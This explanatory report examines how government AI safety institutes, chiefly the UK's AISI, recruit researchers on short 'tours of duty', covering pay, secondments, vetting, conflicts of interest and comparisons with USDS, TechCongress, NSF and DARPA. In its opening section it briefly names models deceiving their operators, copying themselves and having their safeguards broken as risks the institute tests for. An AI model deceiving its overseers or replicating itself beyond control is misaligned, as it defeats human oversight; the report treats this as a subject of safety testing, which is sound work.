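# Tours of duty for AI researchers in government safety institutes

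## What is a tour of duty, and why would an AI safety institute use one?

A government AI safety institute is a public research body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, studies ways to make them safer, and reports its findings to ministers and officials. The UK opened the first in November 2023, when its Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team formed earlier that year, became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and began as the US AI Safety Institute. Such institutes recruit researchers from AI companies and universities, some of them only for a limited time. A stint like this is usually called a "tour of duty".

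The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives ministers' reasons for testing AI inside government. Most evaluations of the strongest systems took place inside the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge that only governments hold, for instance about weapons. The institute would examine whether a model could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, what harm it might do to society, how easily a user could break its safeguards, and whether it could deceive its operators or copy itself. It would not be a regulator or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

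A tester who doesn't know how to get a model to perform at its best will underestimate its abilities and report it as safer than it is, a problem that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the evaluation-capability gap. The people least likely to make that mistake have trained or tested such models themselves, and most of them work for a few companies and university groups. The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff from industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories. If a government trained its own graduates instead, they would still need someone to learn from, and the methods change every few months.

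### Where the phrase comes from

In AI safety institute hiring, a tour of duty is a limited period of government work, usually one to four years, by someone whose career is mainly elsewhere. Tours are hard to count because the definition depends partly on what the person intends. On a staff list, a researcher who planned to leave after two years looks the same as one who meant to stay but left for a better offer.

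In the armed forces, a tour of duty is a fixed period of combat or service abroad. The Royal Air Force set no official limit on how long a pilot flew operations until 1942, when it introduced tours after its doctors noticed battle fatigue. In Bomber Command, a first tour was 30 successful sorties. The limit protected airmen, and the air force kept their experience because those who finished a tour normally moved to another posting within the service.

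Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, brought the phrase "tour of duty" into management writing in a 2013 Harvard Business Review article with Ben Casnocha and Chris Yeh. Casnocha (2013), in *The New Employer-Employee Compact*, presented it as advice on how large organisations should recruit, train and keep entrepreneurial people. *Tours of Duty* argued that jobs for life had gone and that pretending otherwise forced both employer and employee to lie. They should instead agree on a purpose, a benefit for each and a planned end. At LinkedIn, Hoffman set the first tour at four years, with a talk about the future after two. An employee who had made a real difference to the business could then expect the company's help with the next step, preferably another tour at LinkedIn but possibly a job elsewhere.

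To explain why a tour should last two to four years, Casnocha and his co-authors pointed to software product cycles, the analyst programmes of banks and consultancies, presidential elections and the Olympic Games. The number therefore rests more on observation than on any test. When Hempel (2014), in *Reid Hoffman*, asked Hoffman whether he was encouraging talented people to leave, he said he was, if leaving was right for them. He said that replacements bring new information and that former colleagues pass on what they learn in their new jobs.

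American government technology teams took up the idea in the 2010s. *Tour of Duty Hiring in the Federal Government* (Peña and Stokes, 2019), a guide written in 2016 for federal agencies, uses the term for programmes that bring in executives, entrepreneurs and technologists temporarily. The best known was the US Digital Service, a team of software specialists. Its successor, the U.S. DOGE Service, still offers "tours of service" of at most four years, according to *How we work*.

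In a company, a tour agreement has no legal force, as ASAE's *New HR Strategy* explains, and a good employee can begin another tour the next day. In the US government, the law often limits how long a tour can last. Peña and Stokes describe temporary appointments of up to a year, with one extension, and term appointments that generally end by the fourth year. Only a few hiring powers let an agency make such a post permanent without a new competition. Hoffman wanted tours partly as a way to keep people, but a federal manager may have to let someone go even when both would rather continue.

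### Four arrangements

"Tour of duty" describes a pattern of work that can be arranged under several kinds of contract. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised a 12-to-24-month post that a recruit could fill on a temporary contract, on loan from another department, or on secondment. The researcher's employer is different under each arrangement, which affects whom the researcher has reason to please.

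A secondment is a loan of a worker to another organisation. Civil Service Careers' *GovXchange programme* recommends that secondees stay on their home organisation's terms and conditions, and the two organisations agree the rest. When officials go out to a company, the Civil Service usually keeps them on its own payroll and the company repays the salary. If the same arrangement applied in the other direction, a researcher seconded from an AI company to AISI would remain the company's employee. Either AISI would repay the salary, with the public paying company rates, or the company would subsidise the body that tests its products.

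Secondments are short. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026) gives a length of 6 to 12 months, while Civil Service Careers' *Civil Service Secondments* allows up to two years and requires a business case for longer ones. The Welsh Government (2026) also sets a two-year limit, with exceptions.

Academics can also keep their university post and work part of the week for government. The University of Oxford permits part-time secondments but requires an agreement about which job takes priority when the two conflict. Fellowships involve a third party. Peña and Stokes describe the American Association for the Advancement of Science model, in which an outside partner recruits candidates and makes the first selection. TechCongress, which places technologists in the offices of the US Congress, is another example.

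| Arrangement | Who employs and pays | How long | Where loyalties may divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term appointment | The government department does both | 12 to 24 months in AISI's 2024 advert; generally up to four years for US federal terms | Towards the next employer, and towards any company shares the researcher still holds |
| Secondment | The home organisation remains the employer and usually runs the payroll; the host may repay the salary | Six months to two years | Towards the home organisation, which expects the researcher back and may own the model under test |
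| Part-time post alongside a university job | Each employer pays for its share of the week, or the university pays and government repays its part | As long as both agree; two years at most for an Oxford secondment | Between two sets of duties in the same week, and towards companies that fund the university work |
| Externally funded fellowship | An outside funder pays, and either the funder or the host is the employer | The funder decides; often a year or two | Towards the funder's aims, and towards whoever might offer the next post |

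Employers try to limit these conflicts through declarations and contract terms. Government Digital and Data asks applicants to declare outside interests, and the Welsh Government's secondment agreements include conditions on conflicts of interest and on jobs after government.

Putting someone on the government payroll doesn't end their ties to their old company either. LawAI's *US Tech Force* examines a federal programme, announced in December 2025, that aims to hire about 1,000 technologists a year for one or two years. Company nominees must resign or take unpaid leave, but many hold shares or options that mature years later, and the programme expects them to keep these, subject to review. Ethics officials may have to judge each conflict of interest separately, and their decision can change when a fellow moves to a new project. The difficulty is greatest for senior engineers, who have the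 most pay at stake.

### The case for short stints

The plainest argument for a tour of duty is about pay. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert put most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. That is generous for the civil service, and at the top level almost half of it is a special allowance for technical staff. Leading AI companies pay senior researchers much more, a large part of it in shares. Someone who would never accept the lower pay for a whole career might accept it for two years. TechInformed makes this case for the Tech Force, arguing that two years gives a senior engineer time to build a working system while limiting what they give up.

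There is some testimony that the appeal works. Jennifer Tress, who had run recruitment at 18F, a federal digital consultancy, told Peña and Stokes that it had no trouble finding willing people. But she was describing her own programme, and nobody tested how many similar candidates would have taken a permanent job.

Knowledge of the newest models also loses value quickly. A researcher who left an AI company last spring knows which training methods its staff were using and which tests they distrusted, but after four years in government, much of that knowledge will be outdated. Rotation brings in researchers with more recent experience. AISI's staff can keep up with what leading models do because they have access before release, but they have less opportunity to see how the companies now build them.

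A fixed end date may also help. The US Digital Service's director of talent told GovCIO Media, in *USDS Developing Innovative Approach to Private-Sector Hiring*, that recruits arrive knowing their time is limited and try to get as much done as they can. That is plausible for a website with a launch date, but the advantage is less clear in research, where a deadline can also push people towards questions they can finish in time.

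### The case against

Short tours have worked worst in the military, where the term "tour of duty" comes from. Ronald Neumann was an infantry officer in Vietnam. When his tour ended, his company was about to return to an area where it had fought months before, and he was the only one left who knew where the enemy's trails and positions were. *Lessons We Should Have Learned from Vietnam* (Neumann, 2022) quotes the American adviser John Paul Vann: "We don't have 12 years' experience. We have one year 12 times." Neumann later became US ambassador in Kabul, where nearly all of his senior staff left within three months of his arrival.

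A research institute can retain more knowledge through staff rotations than an infantry company can, because it keeps code, test results and papers. But much is never recorded, such as why a team dropped a promising test or which contact at a company answers questions candidly. An army also keeps the soldiers it rotates, while an institute loses access to researchers who return to industry unless it stays in touch with them, as Hoffman advised.

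Projects can stop when the short-term hires running them leave. Peña and Stokes report several such cases among the Presidential Innovation Fellows, outside specialists whom the White House placed in agencies. In these cases, the fellows had worked only with senior leaders, so nobody else in the organisation understood what the work was for. Permanent staff may also resent newcomers who "swoop in" to fix a problem and then leave. Peña and Stokes propose seating short-term hires among willing career staff, but this burdens the permanent employees with teaching every new arrival.

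A tour of duty can also create a conflict of interest if participants favour the company they expect to work for next. An article reposted by Lambert in *Trump Admin Reinvents US Digital Services Program* objects that Tech Force engineers know exactly where they will be working in two years, and therefore whose interests to serve. This overstates the guarantee, because according to TechInformed the companies have made no firm agreement to hire people who complete the programme. But the objection holds for engineers on unpaid leave, who do have a job to return to. It is stronger for a safety institute than for an agency modernising its databases, because the institute's researchers judge the products of the firms most likely to hire them next.

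### What the length of stay costs

The shorter the average stay, the more researchers an institute must hire each year to maintain its size. When an organisation is neither growing nor shrinking, its staff equals its yearly hires multiplied by the average stay in years. A hypothetical institute with 100 researchers must hire 50 a year if they stay for two years on average, and 25 a year if they stay for four.

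If each newcomer spends the first three months on vetting and learning the job, a two-year stint loses an eighth of its time and a four-year stint loses a sixteenth. Of the 100 people on the payroll, about 88 are fully at work with two-year stints and about 94 with four-year stints. The longer stints therefore add about six working researchers, require 25 fewer searches a year, and save the time colleagues would have spent teaching additional newcomers.

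Longer stays also make researchers' knowledge of industry less current. If everyone serves the full term and arrivals are spread evenly, the average researcher has been out of industry and in government for one year at the two-year institute and two years at the four-year institute. The institute therefore cannot build up more government experience among its staff without making their industry experience less recent. Which matters more depends on the job. Someone who devises new attacks on the latest models probably needs recent industry experience, while someone who runs a testing programme over several generations of models needs longer experience in government.

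Three months may be too low. LawAI puts security clearance for the average new US federal employee at two to six months or more. If clearance comes before the first day, the institute loses impatient candidates instead of working time. If it comes afterwards and takes six months, a researcher on a two-year tour spends the first quarter of it unable to do any work that requires clearance. Recruits from abroad face a harder limit in Britain. Not every post at the AI Security Institute needs vetting, but the vetting level called Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. A researcher who moved from California for a two-year tour would typically meet that requirement around the time the tour ended.

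The calculation also depends on how long people actually stay, which can be well below the maximum in their contracts. In 2021 the US Digital Service (USDS) allowed tours of up to four years, but most people served one or two. Neumann recommends at least three years for senior people and two for the leaders under them, with staggered tours so that new arrivals can learn from those who remain. An institute that hires its whole first team at once on two-year tours won't have this overlap, because all the tours will end together.

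## How did the UK bring researchers in from companies and universities?

In June 2023, when the investor Ian Hogarth started as chair of the taskforce that became AISI, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused his PhD in April to join. Hogarth promised to track progress by the research team's total years of frontier AI experience. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at more than 50 years after 11 weeks. Hogarth reported in *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that it had reached 150 by 30 October.

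Hogarth offered the team's total years of experience as a metric for state capacity, a government's ability to do a task with its own people, knowledge, tools and authority, but it is closer to a measure of recruitment. A team with 150 years of experience could be 15 people with ten years each or 50 people with three. The Taskforce's two progress reports don't give a headcount or make clear whether a professor who came in for part of the week counted in full. The total also rises on the day a researcher starts, before they have tested anything. It doesn't change when someone leaves and an equally experienced person arrives, even though the team has lost whatever the first person had learned about working in government. Still, counting experience was reasonable for a team that was only 11 weeks old and had done little work that could be judged.

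The early recruits came on different terms. Yarin Gal became research director but kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the international AI summit that November. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit they had co-founded. Jade Leung left OpenAI to join. Rumman Chowdhury worked with the Taskforce on harms to society while remaining chief executive of her own organisation, Humane Intelligence.

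Of the recruits named in the two reports, only Leung came straight from a leading AI company, where she had worked on governance. Other team members had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft. The Taskforce also drew on people at 11 partner organisations. One partner, ARC Evals, had already tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Neither report states how long anyone served. The closest detail is a promise that the usual rules on leaving government would apply to appointees "when their term comes to an end", which suggests fixed terms.

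### Hiring without open competition

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to choose its staff on merit, after a fair and open competition. Section 12 lets the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of civil service recruitment, waive the competition where the needs of the service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten permitted kinds of these "appointments by exception", including temporary appointments, secondments and appointments for highly specialist skills.

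Departments can make most temporary appointments without the Commission's approval. They need approval in advance if the appointment will last more than two years, or if the salary reaches the minimum for pay band 2 of the Senior Civil Service, the level of a director. The salary rule can apply to AISI's research engineers because AISI can pay them as much as a director.

By the summer of 2024, AISI was already hiring this way at lower grades. According to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request, the department made 13 appointments by exception that July. It called this typical and said many recent ones were technical staff for AISI with skills the civil service lacked. A list in DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a second request has 15 entries for 4 July to 19 August, five of them AISI technical staff in middle grades.

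For better-paid researchers, DSIT would have had to find each candidate and then ask the Civil Service Commission to approve that person's appointment. In 2024 AISI asked the Commission for help, and together they piloted class approvals, which let a department get approval for several appointments by exception before it has chosen the candidates. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the pilot worked.

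DSIT first argued in a business case that AISI had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it needed. The Commission then approved a small number of appointments in advance, with conditions on the type of role and the method of selection. Candidates had to complete technical and behavioural interviews. AISI could then make appointments without a separate application for each. DSIT reported the appointments to the Commission, which checked that they met the conditions. As AISI's selection and reporting improved, the Commission raised the number of people AISI could appoint.

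Every six months the Civil Service Commission publishes the job titles of senior staff appointed under such approvals, along with their names unless it considers them confidential. It has since extended the method to other organisations. In 2024–25 it issued ten class approvals, including one that let the Ministry of Defence bring Australian staff into its nuclear submarine programme for up to five years (Civil Service Commission, 2025).

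The Commission presents the AISI pilot as a success and supports this with a quote from Leung, whom it calls AISI's Chief Technology Adviser. It published neither the size of the allowance nor how long hiring took before and after the change. Its benchmark was the one week that it said these candidates normally expect between applying and starting work, but it named no company that hires so fast. AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* describes one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews for technical posts, plus background checks, which would be hard to fit into a week.

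An employer can find a good candidate through interviews and still miss a better one who never heard of the job. AISI reduced that risk by advertising publicly in 2024, even though the advert labelled the contract "not fair and open". In the wider system, some appointments of people with Labour Party links led to accusations of cronyism in 2024, and the Commission reviewed departments' use of exceptions. Brecknell (2024) reported in *Appointments row* that the Commission was "largely satisfied". The Commission also audited DSIT's recruitment as a whole and rated it "fair", the second of four grades.

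### How long the posts last

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) provides the best evidence on contract length. It lists 15 AISI appointees between April and October 2025, all on temporary appointments approved for 24 months. They include the heads of alignment and testing and the chief information security officer. None of the 15 was on secondment, although other bodies on the list used secondments, including the competition regulator, which borrowed lawyers for five to eight months.

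Departments need the Commission's permission to keep an appointee beyond two years, so the two-year figure may reflect that rule more than anyone's plans. Appointees can stay longer. In 2024–25 the Commission considered 233 requests from across the civil service to extend appointments below director level beyond two years or beyond an agreed term. It approved 216 as submitted and refused four. Departments can also make a temporary appointee permanent through a merit-based process that the Commission has approved.

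The adverts are less consistent. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) offered 12 to 24 months, and existing civil servants could join only on loan. In an undated advert, *Cyber Security researcher*, AISI asked for a commitment of at least 24 months and four days a week. A 2025 advert, *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, included the standard wording about fair and open competition, yet a data scientist with the same job title appears on the Commission's list of exceptions. Two more recent adverts give no contract length.

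These records don't show what share of AISI's staff are on fixed terms. The Commission's list covers only appointments made as exceptions to open competition, so it leaves out permanent researchers who were hired through one.

### Pay, access and vetting

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sets pay at five levels. Its July 2026 advert *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* lists a salary of £145,000 at the top level, made up of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 technical allowance. AISI also pays 28.97% of base pay, excluding the allowance, into a pension. That is about £21,600, or 15% of the full salary.

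AISI advertised the same salary range for levels 4 to 6 in July 2026 as in 2024, £85,000 to £135,000. At the bottom of level 4, base pay had risen by £4,860 but the allowance had fallen by the same amount, so a new recruit got a larger pension contribution but no extra salary. Inflation had also reduced what that salary could buy.

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) acknowledged from the start, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." It also recognised that researchers went to AI companies for prestige and the chance to learn, so it set out to offer resources like those at the companies inside government. In June 2023, several companies had promised early access to their models, and the Taskforce supported the construction of Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol.

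The AI Security Institute (AISI) still recruits researchers mainly on influence and access, which its *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* emphasizes first. Recruits can work on unreleased models from several companies, which no single company could offer, and can publish and pursue research without pressure to ship a product. Pay remains a concern, and in 2026 AISI advertised for someone to lead its work on pay and retention, including "non-standard reward approaches".

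AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Non-technical recruits must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or EU settled status. Everyone needs a criminal record check and basic security screening, and AISI strongly prefers people eligible for a counter-terrorist check. The highest clearance, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten years' residence in the UK. Candidates for the security engineering post advertised in July 2026 normally needed five years' residence, so AISI can recruit AI researchers from abroad more easily than security engineers.

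### Conflicts of interest

The Taskforce argued that a neutral third party should develop tests of frontier models, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". Critics can make the same objection to the Taskforce's own recruits and to its chair, Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies. Neither progress report lists his holdings or explains what he did about them.

The Taskforce said it followed the same rules as the rest of government. All appointees came under DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy, and the department's most senior official, not Hogarth, was accountable for its spending. These safeguards are real, but they don't show outsiders what any researcher declared or which work they had to avoid. After its 2024 review, the Commission recommended that departments consider conflicts thoroughly whenever they appoint by exception. By its follow-up a year later, only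 about half of the organisations had fully adopted its recommendations.

The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover both fixed-term and permanent staff when they leave. The rules apply for two years after a senior civil servant leaves, and normally for one year after anyone more junior does. Below the top grades, people must apply for permission to take a new job only in certain circumstances, such as when they have dealt with the new employer or seen its competitors' sensitive information. An AISI researcher who had tested several companies' models would probably have to apply before joining any of them. The department can impose a waiting period, ban the person from lobbying government, or keep them away from particular work. The UK government's *Letter to Lord Pickles* (2022) explains that when someone arrives on secondment, the department sets out how the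 rules will apply to them.

DSIT's published decisions give some idea of the conditions placed on staff who leave for companies. DSIT approved two moves to Anthropic in 2025. A deputy director for international AI policy started there less than three weeks after leaving. She had to avoid contact with the government for three months and could not lobby it on Anthropic's behalf for a year, although she could work on the company's existing agreement with the government. A head of AI engineering joined the day after he left, with no lobbying ban. Both had to promise not to use privileged information. Neither post is labelled as part of AISI, nor are any of the four posts in the DSIT (2026) decisions for January to March. None of the ten decisions across the two lists imposed a waiting period before the new job.

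Lobbying bans suit policy officials better than they suit testers. A company might learn from a former AISI researcher about its rivals' unreleased models, or about the tests its own next model will face. The main protection is the promise about privileged information, but it is hard to check whether people keep it once they have left.

Lord Pickles, who once chaired the committee that advised on the most senior cases, told a House of Commons committee that the Business Appointment Rules were "dead in the water, next to useless, utterly pointless". In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, urged the Cabinet Office to explore penalties for breaking them, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup* quotes Pat McFadden, the minister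 behind a 2025 reform of the system, as complaining instead that the system was too slow and put people off government jobs.

Both complaints matter for short-term researchers. Someone who takes a two-year post and must then wait a year before returning to industry gives up three years of company pay, unless the government pays them during the wait. Stricter rules would protect AISI's independence but make it somewhat harder to recruit.

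In October 2025, the Civil Service Commission took over the cases of the most senior officials who want to take outside jobs. It published its first audit of how departments handle other officials' cases in September 2026, and a review recommending changes to the rules in November. Departments still decide most cases themselves, and they publish decisions only for senior grades. With DSIT's permission, a mid-grade AISI researcher could join a company whose models they had tested, and there would be no public record of the decision.

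## What do the US Digital Service, TechCongress and similar schemes show?

AISI publishes little about who leaves or where they go, so the best evidence on the lasting effects of short government stints comes from other schemes, most of them American. Some have run for decades, and auditors have examined several.

### The US Digital Service

The US Digital Service (USDS) began in 2014, after the crash of Healthcare.gov, the government's health insurance website. It was part of the White House budget office and hired engineers, designers and product managers as federal employees for limited tours. Its *USDS 2016 Impact Report* (2016) describes these staff working alongside digital teams in departments such as Veterans Affairs, Education and Homeland Security. A department with its own team has someone to take over when a USDS engineer leaves, unless the team's members are also on short terms.

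USDS aimed to recruit good people, measurably improve five to eight of the government's most important services, and attract more and better technology suppliers. By mid-2016 it had hired 152 people, according to Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016). But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that USDS measured progress on its other goals only informally. As evidence of better services, its head cited a million visitors to College Scorecard, an Education Department website that USDS had helped with, but that figure doesn't show how much USDS had improved the site.

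GAO also surveyed officials whose projects had received help. Of the 13 who had worked with USDS, nine were satisfied, including six who were very satisfied, and four didn't answer. Of the 31 who had worked with 18F, the other federal digital team, 23 were satisfied and three were moderately dissatisfied. The ratings are good, but they come from a small group and don't show whether the projects kept working after the specialists left. In a later review, GAO found that the two teams did similar work, including advising on projects and recruiting experts.

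By January 2025, USDS had more than 200 people working on projects such as improving the Social Security Administration's website and modernising a disease-tracking system. On 20 January, President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and based his cost-cutting programme, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), there. According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), modernising software remained part of the job, but some staff now also worked on shrinking the federal workforce, cutting regulations and reviewing contracts. A temporary organisation inside USDS did much of this work, and that organisation ended on 4 July 2026.

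The new leadership re-interviewed existing staff and dismissed dozens in February 2025. Another 21 resigned, writing that they did not want to "legitimize DOGE's actions". One source in Nextgov/FCW's *The U.S. DOGE Service is still hiring* (2025) estimated that about 25 people were left by July. Of the 127 employees GAO identified with the title of digital services expert or consultant, 20 were still in their posts in January 2026.

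The takeover may not explain all of those departures. Most USDS staff had stayed for only a year or two, so half or more might have left within a year anyway. In a normal year, though, USDS would have hired replacements while some experienced colleagues were still there to teach them. A government employee told Nextgov/FCW that agencies had struggled to staff projects they had begun with USDS, so at least in those cases, the agencies hadn't learned to manage without it.

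USDS has since rebuilt some of its staff. Nextgov/FCW's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* (2026) reported that in January 2026 it was inviting applicants to begin a "tour of civic duty". In FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026), a USDS director estimated that it had about 90 employees by April. He said it was hiring mid-career people and was "really just focused on driving technology strategies for agencies". Its acting head, Amy Gleason, had worked there before, so at least one former recruit has returned to government.

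USDS proved so fragile less because of its short contracts than because a president could rewrite its structure and powers without Congress. A USDS official told GAO that both come from executive orders. Permanent contracts might not have saved the staff, because the administration pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of government in 2025. Meanwhile, some people who had done DOGE's cost-cutting work moved into permanent agency jobs, a few as chief information officers.

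### TechCongress and the jobs that follow

TechCongress is a nonprofit whose fellows spend a year with a member or committee of Congress. Its first fellows had science or engineering backgrounds, and it has since admitted economists, geneticists and journalists. Donors fund the programme. TechCongress says in a job-board profile that it takes no money from companies and that no funder provides more than 20% of its budget.

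TechCongress had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, and 35 of them (27%) had gone on to full-time jobs as congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). The five who took such jobs in 2025 included a senator's policy adviser covering AI and export controls, and a specialist on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Congress gained people who could explain the technology and draft a bill, but the count doesn't show how long they stayed.

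TechCongress also gives broader figures, which don't quite agree. According to the job-board profile, more than two-thirds of fellows are in the public sector after their fellowship. Elsewhere, TechCongress says two-thirds of its alumni are in "the public sector and social impact spaces", which presumably includes charities. The share still in government could therefore be well below two-thirds.

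People who apply for a public service fellowship already want to work in government, so a high retention rate may be weak evidence of the fellowship's effect. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* therefore compares how the careers of fellows and unsuccessful finalists changed over time, using more than 2,000 applicants to four other American programmes. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job. The gap then shrank but was still significant eight years after the fellowship began.

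The comparison with finalists makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to enthusiasm, although selectors may have picked the people most likely to stay. The result also covers public service fellowships in general, and few of those fellows would have been turning down the pay that a leading AI company offers an experienced researcher.

Whether a scheme leads to a permanent job probably matters as well. The US Digital Corps, a two-year federal programme for technologists early in their careers, was meant to do so, whereas TechCongress fellows have to find an office that will hire them. *USDC celebrates third anniversary* (2024), published by GSA, which runs the Digital Corps, reports that the programme had hired more than 150 people by August 2024 and that 95% of its first cohort chose to continue in government. Despite this retention rate, the Digital Corps had taken on no new class in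 Trump's second term by May 2026.

### Scientists on loan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments, and certain nonprofits and research centres. The Act does not cover ordinary companies, so an agency could not use it to borrow a researcher from a commercial AI developer. A loan lasts up to two years and can be extended to four. FEDweek's *Intergovernmental Mobility Program Little Used, GAO Says* reports that agencies make little use of the Act, even though the loans are quick and fairly easy to arrange.

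The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds about a quarter of federally supported basic research at American universities, makes heavy use of temporary staff called "rotators". GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) found that it had between 162 and 190 of them at a time from 2008 to 2017, about 12% of its workforce. Some recommend which research to fund, and others run whole divisions. In November 2017, rotators held 29 of the 88 executive posts in NSF's scientific directorates.

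The home university continues to pay the rotator, and NSF repays most of the cost. Because the university sets the salary, the federal pay cap doesn't apply. In 2017, 63 of 162 rotators earned more than $187,000, the maximum for senior federal executives. Those 63 earned about $224,000 on average, and more than half of them worked in computing or engineering. An agency can therefore pay a computer scientist roughly what a university would, without changing its own pay scale.

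NSF's inspector general calculated that in 2012 the agency spent about $6.7 million more on rotators than permanent employees would have cost. NSF began requiring universities to contribute 10% in 2017, and *Rotator Study* (Freyman 2022), an internal evaluation, found that by 2019 rotators cost less than comparable permanent staff. But the study compared only salaries and benefits. Living allowances, travel and other extras for rotators averaged about $5 million a year from 2008 to 2017. Including them might reverse the result, although NSF has since cut some of them.

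The vast majority of rotators return to their home institutions. NSF can keep working because most of its staff are permanent and rotators do the same jobs alongside them, but it acknowledged in its staffing plan that constant turnover made handovers difficult. GAO criticised NSF for having no strategy for balancing rotators with permanent staff and for never fully evaluating what rotators contributed. NSF replied that rotators were so mixed in with other staff that evaluating them separately was hard.

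Freyman wrote the later study in response to that criticism. It reports which states and types of university rotators come from, their ethnic backgrounds and their cost. It doesn't test whether they choose better research than permanent staff do, though that expectation is the main reason for bringing them in.

### Why DARPA can replace its experts

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, relies on rotation more than NSF does. Its roughly 100 programme managers come from universities, companies, the armed forces and government laboratories, and usually stay for three to five years. Most are federal employees, many hired under a special power that allows higher pay, and others are on loan. Afterwards they move to companies, universities or other government jobs.

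A DARPA manager designs a research programme and chooses outside teams to carry it out. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so the engineers and equipment are at universities and companies and stay there when the manager leaves. The contracts are with the government, so a successor inherits the budget, the milestones and the teams.

Other people provide continuity at DARPA. Career staff handle contracts, money, law and security, and military research offices manage many of the contracts for the agency. Technical support contractors often serve several managers in turn and remember what earlier ones tried. Anyone proposing a programme must also answer a standard set of questions, which George Heilmeier introduced as director in the 1970s. They include what is new in the approach, who would care if it succeeded, and how to check progress. A newcomer can learn from the answers why the programme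 exists.

DARPA also has a large budget and a military that may buy what it develops, and nobody has run a version of it with permanent managers for comparison. Its record shows that an agency can survive constant rotation of its experts, but not that rotation caused its successes.

### The newest schemes

The US Tech Force hoped to hire its first 1,000 recruits, most of them early in their careers, as early as the end of March 2026. By May it had made up to 200 hires, but only ten had started work. About 60 were at work in June and about 500 in November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, said the programme was "going really well". Central recruitment has not removed the delays because each agency still has to hire, onboard and fund its own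 recruits, as LawAI explains.

Tech Force pays between $150,000 and $200,000, while the Digital Corps started its fellows in Washington at $86,000. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) cites a person familiar with the programme who questioned the effect of this difference on colleagues' morale and said applicants lacked the experience usual at the grade they were offered. The plan to borrow managers from companies has moved even more slowly, and only three or four were in the process of joining in May.

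Recruits may try to stay after two years, but the Tech Force doesn't necessarily expect them to. Many work in separate Tech Force teams, and OPM's *Making Government Cool Again* promises engineers they will work directly with "the most senior leaders". Some Presidential Innovation Fellows worked only with senior leaders, and their projects stopped when they left. The first Tech Force terms don't end until 2028, so it is too early to know whether Tech Force projects will stop in the same way.

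Britain's Open Source AI Fellowship is a 12-month pilot run by Meta, DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. Fellows join a DSIT team to build tools such as AI assistants that can process sensitive documents without sending them outside government. The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) requires applicants to work for a UK organisation on a contract that outlasts the fellowship. The scheme repays the employer up to £85,000 of salary a year. Fellows are therefore likely to return to their old jobs, leaving behind mainly software that DSIT will need someone to maintain.

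In this comparison, an asterisk marks a figure or finding from the scheme itself or the agency that runs it.

| Scheme | Who pays | Length of stay | People | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | Federal government | Up to four years, but mostly one or two | Over 200 before January 2025; about 90 in April 2026* | GAO counted departures but not next jobs |
| TechCongress | Donors, but no companies* | One year | 130 by December 2025* | 35 became congressional staff* |
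| US Digital Corps | Federal government | Two years | Over 150 hired by August 2024* | 95% of the first cohort chose to stay in government* |
| NSF rotators under the 1970 Act | Home institution, with NSF repaying most of it | Up to four years | 162 in 2017 | Vast majority returned to their home institutions* |
| DARPA programme managers | Mostly the federal government | Usually three to five years | Roughly 100 | Companies, universities and other government jobs |
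| US Tech Force | The agency that hires them | Two years | About 500 at work by November 2026* | First terms end in 2028 |
| Open Source AI Fellowship | Employer, repaid up to £85,000 a year | 12 months | Pilot scheme | Employers expect them back |

### Lessons for an institute that tests its recruits' former employers

An AI safety institute could copy DARPA's division of labour fairly easily. Permanent staff would look after the testing software, the records of past tests and the agreements with companies, while short-term researchers devised new tests. If the institute wanted some of those researchers to stay, it could follow the Digital Corps and offer them a route to a permanent job from the start. It should also decide early how to judge results, because USDS and NSF both found it easier to count people than to show what those people had improved.

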